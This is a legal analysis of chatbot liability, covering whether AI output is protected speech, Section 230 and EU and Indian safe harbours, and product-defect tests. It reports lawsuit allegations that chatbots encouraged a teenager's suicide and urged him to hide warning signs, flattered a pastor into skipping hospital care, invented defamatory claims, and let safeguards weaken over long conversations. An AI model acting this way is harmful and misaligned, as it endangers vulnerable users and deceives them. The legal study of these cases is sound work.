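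Conway found more help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority thought a platform expresses something when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Barrett agreed, but left open whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to identify them. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of such a tool, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage of the case.

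Conway declined to decide whether chatbot output is protected speech before anyone had gathered evidence. She could have ruled for the company later, but the case settled before she returned to the question. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought Garcia's suit, overstates her ruling when it writes in its account of the case that the outputs "are not protected speech".

Conway's use of Barrett's opinion is open to criticism. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that Barrett was discussing a platform's right to make editorial decisions. Conway had just accepted that the rights at stake were the users'. The commentary also argues that *Brown* should have settled the matter, since Character.AI obviously has characters and dialogue. The free-speech group FIRE (2025), in a brief supporting an immediate appeal, added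 that Barrett was writing only for herself and had said only that the result "might" be different. These are good objections to the order, but they don't show that output is speech, which it must be for users' right to receive speech to apply.

### Is it speech if nobody meant it?

The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should protect what models produce. They based this partly on the rights of the companies that create the models, but more on the rights of users to read the output and use it in their own writing.

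FIRE puts more weight on the developer's own rights. It argues that a company expresses itself by choosing training material and fine-tuning a model to produce the answers it wants, much as a parade organiser does by choosing who may march. The comparison is imperfect because a parade organiser approves each group, while nobody at Character Technologies approved the messages Sewell received. A company might also regret making this argument to a jury, because it would be claiming a message to a suicidal boy as its own expression. Character Technologies raised only its users' rights.

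FIRE's argument from consequences is stronger. If output were not speech at all, the government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or to mention the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, when a student asks about military history. It is hard to imagine a court upholding either law, so output probably has some protection. But it does not follow that a chatbot's advice to one user gets as much protection as a newspaper editorial.

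FIRE also cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The case supports FIRE's argument less than it seems to, because someone who uses AI to make a satirical video is expressing his own view, unlike someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the reply.

The opposing argument is that nobody means what a chatbot writes. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway's court that a language model generates text statistically, without human intent or expressive purpose. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* makes a similar case, drawing on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that a language model's text has no communicative intent.

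Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not the speech of the company or the user. Game designers decide what their games convey, he argues, but developers build a model to be able to produce almost anything, including opinions that none of them has ever held or considered. He compares the model's answers to a child's remarks, which are not her parents' speech. He also argues that asking a question does not make the answer the user's own. Salib still considers the First Amendment relevant, because a law about AI can interfere with people's own listening and speaking.

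This seems right about developers, at least for most individual answers, but it is less convincing about users. Someone who asks ChatGPT how central banks set interest rates can learn from the answer even if no human intended it. *Lamont* doesn't quite settle whether users have a right to receive such answers, because the propaganda in that case had human authors, though they were abroad. But if the right to receive speech exists so that people can inform themselves, it would be odd for it to exclude useful text just because no human wrote it.

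TLPC also compares free speech with copyright, which US law denies to works without a human author. The comparison is weak because copyright does not cover plain facts either, yet the First Amendment protects people who publish them. The clinic's argument that Conway needed evidence before she could rule is stronger. Engineers could testify about how much a developer's choices determine a given kind of answer, which is partly a factual question.

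### What the older cases would mean for chatbots

Even if a court decides that output is speech, the claimant could still win if the words fall into a category that the First Amendment protects less or not at all. One such category is incitement, which under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) includes speech only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

Courts have used this test, or one close to it, to reject many suits against media companies. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a girl said that her attackers had copied a scene from a television film. A California appeals court ruled against her because the film did not incite anyone, and warned that liability would lead broadcasters to avoid controversial material. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold broadcasters liable after a boy said that years of violent television had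 led him to kill. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), which concerned a Tupac Shakur album and the shooting of a Texas state trooper, the judge feared that liability would lead companies to sell only the blandest music.

*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is the most awkward precedent for the families suing OpenAI. A 19-year-old had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, including the song "Suicide Solution". Although suicide is not a crime in California, the state appeals court adapted the incitement test and held that the music was neither intended nor likely to cause a listener's imminent suicide. *McCollum* and *Olivia N.* are published decisions, so the San Francisco judge handling the ChatGPT cases would have to follow them or explain why a chatbot is different.

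Osbourne recorded his song years earlier for anyone who wanted to buy it, whereas a chatbot answers one person and can respond to what that person has just said. Sewell's last exchange with the chatbot came moments before he shot himself, so a claimant like Garcia would have less trouble showing imminence than the McCollums did. Intent would be harder to show, because a model is not a person who can intend a death and the company's staff normally don't know about the conversation.

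Courts have been less protective of words addressed to a single vulnerable person. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction. At 17, she had told her boyfriend over the phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. If a chatbot sent similar messages, a claimant could argue that they deserve no more protection than Carter's words did. But Carter knew what was happening and pressed him to go through with it. A company that failed to train its model well enough is less culpable, and the case does not establish that carelessness is enough to defeat a free-speech defence.

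Professional advice may offer a better comparison. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient to take a lethal dose can be sued for malpractice, even though the advice was speech. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about an investment newsletter, Justice Byron White distinguished publishing for the general public from personally handling a client's affairs and exercising judgement on the client's behalf. A chatbot that recommends a dose after asking about a user's weight and symptoms seems closer to a personal adviser, while one that explains Stoicism seems closer to the newsletter, even if it adapts the explanation to the reader.

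Strict liability is especially vulnerable to a free-speech defence. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make a publisher liable for defamation without fault. If a state cannot impose liability without fault for a damaging falsehood, which has little constitutional value, it is hard to see why it could do so for a conversation that contained no falsehood. A claimant whose case depends on what the chatbot wrote may therefore do better to sue in negligence, even though she would have to prove carelessness.

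Defamation suits are also evidence about whether a model's output is speech, but they don't settle the question. A court could decide that readers understood a sentence as a factual claim without deciding that the Constitution protects it. FIRE's argument that output could not defame anyone if it were not speech is therefore a little too simple. In *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge let an activist's defamation suit proceed after Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The judge applied the usual constitutional rule that a public figure must show the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. But she took no position on whether defamation claims over AI output are viable.

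The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University test the other end of the range, where the answers were mostly facts. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy, how certain guns worked and what kinds of shooting attracted attention. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

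The closest precedent in Joshi's favour is *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. Elizabeth Nolan Brown points out in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that people ask about guns, crowds and past shootings for many innocent reasons. If the answers were as neutral as OpenAI maintains, the company has a good defence to any claim that ChatGPT should not have given them. Joshi's complaint that ChatGPT failed to recognise a threat across many conversations is different because it concerns how OpenAI monitored them.

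### Safeguards that leave the words alone

A free-speech defence is strongest when the claimant objects to particular ideas and weakest when she says the chatbot lacked a safeguard that would work the same way whatever it wrote. Courts call a rule requiring such a safeguard content-neutral, and uphold it if it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at particular ideas must usually pass a far stricter test.

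FIRE's brief relies on *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), which casts doubt on this distinction. In that suit over allegedly addictive video games, the claimants said that the companies could have fixed the defective features without changing any content. The judge was unpersuaded and compared this to saying that a ban on cliffhangers would not affect a book's content. The comparison is fair for a complaint about how a game rewards its players, but it seems less apt for one about parental controls.

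A claim over missing age checks looks safest, although requiring such checks raises constitutional problems too. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites verify their users' ages. That would help a claimant like Garcia, who objected partly to sexual messages. But an age check on a general-purpose chatbot would restrict far more speech, and children also have free-speech rights. In *Brown*, the Court struck down a ban on selling them violent games. In May 2026, free-speech concerns led a federal judge to refuse to lift an order blocking a Texas law that required age checks in app stores, according to a report by Brown.

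Age checks would also not protect most of the people in the early ChatGPT cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims involving users aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

A claimant might also target a chatbot's memory, arguing that the company should have limited how long a conversation could run or how much the system retained from earlier ones. Either limit would change later answers, but it would apply equally to a user discussing suicide and one planning a holiday. A claim that the system should have forgotten only the user's dark thoughts would be harder to defend as content-neutral.

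Requiring a crisis referral makes the company add words, but only when the user raises a particular subject. Courts have sometimes allowed the government to require short, factual statements, such as warnings in advertising, and a helpline number is clearly factual. But in some cases the chatbot may already have given a referral. Joel Gavalas is suing Google over the suicide of his son Jonathan. He says Google's Gemini chatbot drew Jonathan into imaginary "violent missions". Google replied that Gemini had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. If so, his father's case has to rest on what else Gemini wrote, or on its failure to stop.

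A model can alert another person without changing what it tells the user. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini, which she used on a school-issued laptop, helped her plan her suicide and never alerted her parents or school. Joshi similarly says that ChatGPT should have told someone that the police might need to investigate. Brown objects that people would become wary of asking about guns or mental health, and that the police would receive many useless reports. Her objection is much stronger for adults at home than for a child on a school laptop.

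Claims that the model should have refused or answered differently are the hardest to separate from speech. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss Gavalas's suit, arguing that his complaints about Gemini's design were really about its output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). In its July reply, Google added that he could not base a claim on editorial judgements about when Gemini should refuse to respond (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)).

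Barrett's opinion in *Moody* gives Google some support. She thought an algorithm could carry out a person's expressive choice, and a company's policy on which requests to refuse is much closer to a human choice than any single answer from the model. But a company's staff can also examine and test a policy before anyone is hurt. If they knew that the model often encouraged suicidal users and left it unchanged, a claimant could say she is suing over that decision rather than an idea, although the jury would still have to judge the messages.

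In its May motion, Google also argued that courts have consistently rejected product claims over intangible ideas to avoid the "difficult" First Amendment questions such claims raise. A judge who agreed could dismiss Gavalas's product claims without deciding whether Gemini's output is speech.

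## Do safe harbours for online intermediaries cover text a model writes?

A safe harbour protects an online intermediary, such as a web host or a forum, from liability for material that other people supply. The United States, the European Union and India each have one. A chatbot company that qualified could defeat many claims without arguing about whether its chatbot is a product or its answers are speech. But it would have to show that the harmful material came from someone else, which is hard to do when its own model wrote the text. The defence is also hard to reconcile with FIRE's argument that a developer expresses itself through its model's output.

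### Section 230 in the United States

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its main provision bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider" (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*). So a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote it but not Meta (Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026).

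A company that relies on this provision must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another content provider. Chatbot companies easily meet the first requirement, which covers almost any service that gives many users access to a server. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, cases often depend on whether the company created or developed the content itself.

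The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Taken literally, "in part" might include a website that corrects the spelling in a post. Courts therefore ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the statute protected the site for whatever users chose to write in a blank comments box, but not for the mandatory questions and answers, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law.

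Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search about a surgeon, and it finds a patient's review falsely accusing her of leaving a swab inside him. If the chatbot quotes the review, Section 230 probably protects the chatbot's company, because the patient made the accusation. Most courts treat the choice of what to display as part of publishing. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where the platform had recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a child. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the ruling may put other AI features at risk.

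Summaries are a harder case. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together fragments of neighbouring entries on a legal website, so that Colin O'Kroley seemed to have been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Google, which had only trimmed and reformatted the text automatically. The ruling was generous, since the website itself had not made the false suggestion. The statute also lists software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the services it covers. A company could argue that Congress is unlikely to have listed tools that digest content if digesting it removed their protection. But the list only determines who is eligible, and the information must still come from someone else. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that LiveRamp, a company accused of compiling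 and selling files on people, was the content provider of those files. According to Crowell & Moring, courts have yet to decide how to treat AI summaries.

The material-contribution test is ambiguous when a chatbot paraphrases. Suppose the chatbot writes, in its own words, that the surgeon left a swab inside a patient. The company should win if the test is who made the statement unlawful, since that was the patient who wrote the review, but lose if the test is who wrote the sentence. The first reading is closer to *Roommates.com*, but it would protect only a faithful paraphrase. A chatbot that changed "a patient" to "several patients", or left out the reviewer's "I think", would have made the accusation worse.

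If the chatbot invents a claim that the surgeon lost her licence, the company can hardly say that another provider supplied it. The digital-rights group EFF (2026), which generally defends Section 230, accepts that the statute would not apply to such a fabrication. According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court argument in 2023, saying that AI generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting". A company might argue that its model learned everything it writes from other people's text. In the Daily Journal, one of Robby Starbuck's lawyers answered, borrowing a point from Eugene Volokh, that people also build their sentences from words they have encountered, and that this does not excuse them from libel.

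The user could also be the other content provider. Someone who tells a chatbot to write that the surgeon lost her licence has supplied the falsehood, even if the model worded it. EFF sees a large grey area where an output blends the user's material with the model's. A deployer that licenses its model could try arguing that the developer is the other provider. The wording of Section 230 seems to allow this, but a deployer whose system instructions contributed to the harmful answer would still be responsible "in part".

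### Meta's AI-written advertisements

The closest American ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors said that scammers had used Facebook and Instagram to promote a nearly worthless Chinese penny stock. Meta offered advertisers a tool that used generative AI to write variations of their ads. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the March 2026 decision by Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also presiding over the Soelberg suit against OpenAI. He cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked the tool for an ad asking whether people were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced new text promising "steady weekly income with our proven system".

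Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this text without the scammers' inspiration, but he said the "language is still the creation of Meta". In his ruling on a motion to dismiss, he held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if the investors proved their allegations. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call this conclusion unprecedented and suggest that he could have denied protection on a simpler ground.

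On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Financial professionals had sued over a similar scheme, but they complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its AI had helped write them. Goldman explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that Seeborg thought the scammers alone had chosen to make the false claims. He allowed the professionals to amend their complaint.

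In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because of the same argument that had got the investors past Section 230. If Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, theirs was really a securities claim, and a federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. A bereaved parent would not run into securities law, but insisting that a chatbot's words belong to the company makes it easier for the company to claim them as its own protected speech.

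### Claims about design

A claimant can also avoid Section 230 by showing that her claim does not treat the company as a publisher. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that let users record how fast they were moving. In 2017, three young people died when their car hit a tree at high speed, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents said that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue for negligent design because Snap could have made its app safer without changing or removing anything that users posted.

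Judges in the social media litigation have had to apply this distinction to features that are harder to classify. In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 blocked claims over feeds that never end, but not claims over missing parental controls. It also blocked claims over the timing of notifications about other users' content, but not about the companies' own content.

In Los Angeles, the judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 arguments in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). After losing the first verdict, Meta asked the judge to throw it out on the same ground, arguing that the claimant was addicted to content from other people, not to the platforms themselves (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). That argument would not apply well to a user addicted to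 a chatbot, because the company itself supplies the chatbot's replies.

*Lemmon* therefore matters less to most chatbot claimants than to people suing Instagram. It could still help a claimant if the chatbot repeated text from someone else's web page, or if a Character.AI user wrote the description that made a character dangerous.

### Have chatbot companies used the defence?

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's suit. Google did not use it in its motion against Starbuck either, arguing instead about publication, malice and damages. Section 230 would have been a poor defence there because Starbuck alleged, as Judge Adams recounted, that Google's AI had fabricated both its accusations and its sources. OpenAI did raise Section 230 in November 2025, in its answer to Matthew Raine's suit over the death of his son, but a defendant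 can list a defence in an answer without asking the judge to rule on it.

No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answer. The National Law Review's account of the coordinated ChatGPT cases treats the defence as one that AI companies may still raise. Some lawyers think it could work. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts will continue to extend Section 230 as far as possible. Senator Josh Hawley had earlier proposed a bill to exclude AI-generated content from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

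It could take years for an appeals court to decide whether Section 230 covers text a model writes. In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it protection under Section 230. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services, including small ones, will have to fight expensive lawsuits that should have ended early. The ruling may also mean that chatbot cases settle before any appeals court considers the question.

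### The EU's Digital Services Act

Articles 4 to 6 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, set out the European Union's exemptions for three kinds of service. The exemptions are largely unchanged from a 2000 directive.

Article 4 covers a "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider. It is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose its recipients, or select or modify the information. Article 5 covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies to pass information to other users more efficiently. The provider must leave the information unmodified and promptly remove its copy once it learns that the original is gone. Article 6 covers hosting, which includes social networks and cloud storage. A host is exempt if it does not know about illegal content and, in a claim for damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once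 it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it.

All three articles concern information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. They are limited in this way because a company that merely handles customers' material, often in enormous quantities, cannot be expected to know what is in it. Under the regulation's preamble, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the intermediary itself. An intermediary can also lose them if it stops being neutral and takes an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, a customer's material. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace takes such a role when it helps sellers improve the presentation of their offers. Under that rule, Meta would have difficulty claiming an exemption for ads written by its tool.

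When someone uses ChatGPT, the prompt is information provided by a recipient of the service, but the answer is not, except perhaps where it repeats the prompt. If the user posts the answer on a social network, the network can claim the exemption because it is hosting a recipient's post, but OpenAI cannot claim it for generating the same text.

A quotation from a website is less straightforward. The patient who reviewed the surgeon may never have used the chatbot and did not ask its provider to store or transmit the review. The preamble mentions search engines among the services that might qualify, but leaves open which of the three exemptions, if any, applies to them. Section 230 is broader here because anyone can be "another information content provider".

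The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained. The court treated the overview as Google's own content. The decision supports liability for invented claims but is weaker authority on faithful summaries. Google might have lost a host's exemption anyway, because it did not respond appropriately to a cease-and-desist letter from the publishers.

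Losing an exemption does not make a company liable. The claimant must still prove her case under national law, such as the law of defamation, or under the EU's product liability rules.

### Section 79 in India

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for "third party information" that it makes available or hosts. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on another person's behalf, or provides a service with respect to that record. The definition includes search engines.

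The intermediary keeps the protection if it only provides access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, or if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. In both cases it must also exercise due diligence and follow government rules. A chatbot company could argue that the user initiates each exchange by typing a prompt and is the only person who receives the answer. The condition about selecting and modifying information is harder to meet, because a model composes its answer word by word.

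The company might argue that an automatic process should not count as modification. In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), a copyright case, the Delhi High Court took the view that MySpace had not modified users' uploads when its software automatically changed their format and added advertisements. But a model that invents an accusation changes the substance of the material, which MySpace's software did not do.

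An intermediary also loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court of India interpreted "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge from a court order or a government notification. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to decide which of millions of complaints were justified. This protects intermediaries more than the EU's rule, under which a sufficiently clear complaint from the injured person can give a host the knowledge that ends its exemption. Neither rule suits a chatbot particularly well, because deleting one output, as a host would delete a post, does not stop the model from producing the same falsehood for the next user.

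India's technology ministry acknowledged the uncertainty in its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025. The guidelines say the definition of an intermediary needs clarifying for systems that generate content from prompts or on their own. They suggest that section 79 would not protect many systems that generate or modify content, and recommend amending the Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable. The guidelines are not binding, but they make it harder for a company to present its chatbot as an ordinary intermediary.

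Amendments to the intermediary rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and apply to synthetic audio, images and video that look or sound real and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. An intermediary whose tools can create such material must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful kinds, such as intimate images of people who have not consented. It must label the rest prominently and, where feasible, embed information identifying its source. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers and label those uploads that are. The amendments also cut the time for removing unlawful material after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three.

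An intermediary that breaks these rules can lose its protection, but it is less clear what a company gains by following them. The rules regulate intermediaries whose tools create synthetic media, which implies that an image generator can be an intermediary. That is in some tension with the guidelines. But rules made under an Act cannot remove conditions the Act imposes, so the company would still have to satisfy section 79 to be protected. The labelling duties do not cover a chatbot's written answers, so a company cannot obtain protection for a false sentence by labelling it as AI-generated.

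### One wrong dose under three statutes

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give his two-year-old. The chatbot finds a page on a health website and answers with a dose ten times too high. The father follows the advice and the child suffers liver failure. The model may have misstated a correct dose on the page, or it may have quoted the page's own error exactly.

| Statute | The model introduced the error | The model quoted the page's error |
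|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Probably no protection, because the website did not supply the wrong dose | Probably protected, because the website did |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | No exemption, because no recipient of the service supplied the wrong dose | Doubtful, because the website is not obviously a recipient of the chatbot service |
| Section 79 (India) | Probably no protection, because the model modified the information | Uncertain, because search engines can be intermediaries but the model selected the passage |

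If the model introduced the error, probably none of the three safe harbours would block the father's claim. In the United States he would also argue that he was suing over an unsafe design, as the parents did in *Lemmon*. That argument would be weaker if the model had quoted the page exactly, because preventing the harm would then have meant checking or withholding what someone else had written, which is close to what a publisher does.

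An American company may thus be safer repeating a dangerous page word for word than restating it incorrectly. The father's lawyers would need to know which page the chatbot retrieved and what it contained that day. If the website has since corrected the dose, the company's logs could be the only record of who supplied the error.

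## What counts as a defect when the same prompt can give different answers?

If neither free-speech law nor a safe harbour blocks the claim, a claimant in strict liability must still show that the chatbot was defective. Suppose the father who asked about paracetamol puts the same question to the same model 1,000 times, and it gives the right dose 999 times. A bottler whose thousandth bottle explodes has clearly sold a defective bottle, but it is less clear that one bad answer in 1,000 makes a model defective.

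No US court appears to have settled this question. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the San Francisco court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in the Raine family's suit against OpenAI by early 2026.

### Is one bad answer a manufacturing defect?

A claimant would like a harmful output to count as a manufacturing defect, because that is usually the easiest kind to argue. She only has to show that the unit that injured her fell short of the maker's own specification, without weighing risks against benefits or suggesting a better design.

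Developers do write specifications of a sort. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the February 2025 version said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". A reply that encourages self-harm departs from that specification. The claimant can also point to the 999 good answers, as Escola might have pointed to the sound bottles in the same crate.

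The developer will reply that nothing departed from the design. Every user gets the same model, and its engineers chose to have the software draw tokens at random, so the bad answer was always a possible output. On this view, the Model Spec only states an aim, and falling short of it does not prove a manufacturing defect, just as a skid does not prove that a car left the factory with a part missing.

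Bottlers could make much the same excuse, though. They know their process produces an occasional flawed bottle, and they choose how many to test. Courts still compare the bottle with its specification, whether or not the factory was working as planned. The claimant therefore wins if the model is treated as the factory and each answer as a bottle.

The comparison with bottles breaks down because developers cannot describe in advance a sound answer to most of the questions people ask. They have only general instructions, which can conflict, whereas a bottler can specify even the pressure a sound bottle must withstand. And if every harmful error were a manufacturing defect, developers would be strictly liable for mistakes that no known method could prevent. The judges in *Winter* refused to accept that result for mushroom books. Courts will therefore probably judge random bad answers under the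 rules for design defects.

Manufacturing defects would then be limited to cases where something broke. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that bugs in its infrastructure had worsened some users' answers over several weeks, in some cases putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Those users did not get the system the company had designed. A filter that failed to run on one server would be similar.

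The *Restatement (Third)* also lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, such as brake failure in a new car. This rule probably helps chatbot users less, since language models give wrong answers even when nothing has broken.

### What Raine and Winters allege

The two most detailed sets of allegations about a chatbot's design concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. From January 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him. When he wrote that he wanted somebody to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the signs hidden. The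 complaint also alleges that ChatGPT offered to draft a note to his parents and, on his last night, commented on a photograph of his preparations.

Scott Winters, a pastor in his fifties, sued in July 2026 after blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* gives his account. He had chronic bowel and prostate trouble and felt that doctors had dismissed it. In June 2025 he began to have dizzy spells, one of which stopped him mid-sermon. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. When he mentioned that people at church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he nearly died from the clots. His doctors attributed them to lack of movement and doubted that he had dysautonomia.

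These are allegations that no jury has heard. The complaints identify largely the same features as defects. One is persistent memory, which OpenAI turned on by default. It stored details about each user and drew on them in later conversations, so Winters, who had used ChatGPT for Bible study, got scripture mixed into advice about his symptoms. Another is the model's human-like manner, including phrases such as "I'm here for you". A third is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The complaints quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

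The claimants also say that the safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. Winters describes something similar. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider, but he says such advice became rarer the more he used it and then disappeared.

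The Raines also complain that OpenAI changed the model's rules. Its 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. The May 2024 Model Spec required it to let users feel heard and offer them crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The law firm Tyson & Mendes also lists conflicting objectives among the alleged flaws. For example, the Raines say OpenAI told the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well.

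Their lawyers call OpenAI's statements about safeguards weakening a "distraction" from its decision to change the rules, yet they also plead that weakening as a defect. Both claims could be true, but they need different evidence. Internal documents could show why OpenAI changed a rule, while only tests can show how often a safeguard fails. Their account of the old rule is also open to dispute, because the rule covered requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a boy who says that life feels meaningless is not clearly requesting such content.

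Neither complaint pleads a manufacturing defect. The Raines insist that Adam's death "was not a glitch". That claim supports their request for punitive damages but commits them to arguing that the design was defective.

### What an ordinary user expects

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The EU's test also refers to expected safety, but adds other factors. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California allowed claimants to prove a design defect under either the consumer-expectations test or a risk-utility test. The Raines and Winters plead design defects under both tests.

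The same court narrowed the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A collision had pushed a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro into the floor and smashed her ankles. The court said that jurors may rely on ordinary expectations only when they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Anyone can say that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but few people know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash, so that question called for experts and a weighing of risks and benefits.

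Under this test, the Raines' argument is that nobody expects a chatbot to win a child's trust and then give him instructions for suicide. If they prove those facts, their case is about as close to the exploding car as a chatbot case can get. Winters has a harder case, because most people know that chatbots make mistakes and might expect an occasional wrong answer about their health. He could argue that nobody expects a tool that once sent him to a doctor over a numb thigh to keep him at home when he could not stand up. In his complaint, he instead alleges that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", an allegation that seems to belong to a different lawsuit.

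Random variation makes a test based on users' expectations less useful. An ordinary user may well expect that a chatbot will never encourage a child's suicide, but has no view on whether a dosing error should happen once in 100,000 conversations or once in a million. Taken literally, the test could treat a system as defective for failing once in a billion conversations, but not one that often made mundane, familiar mistakes. Expectations also fall with each widely reported failure, so a bad reputation could make a product less likely to be found defective.

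In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the product liability volume of the *Restatement (Third)*, accept consumer expectations as a complete test only when a product malfunctions. Clune (2024) defends a wider role for the test, arguing that courts have made it more rigorous, that jurors can handle complex designs, and that restricting it hurts the people product liability law was meant to help. The last point has some force for language models, because experts who can analyse them are expensive and developers hold most of the data.

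### Weighing risk against utility

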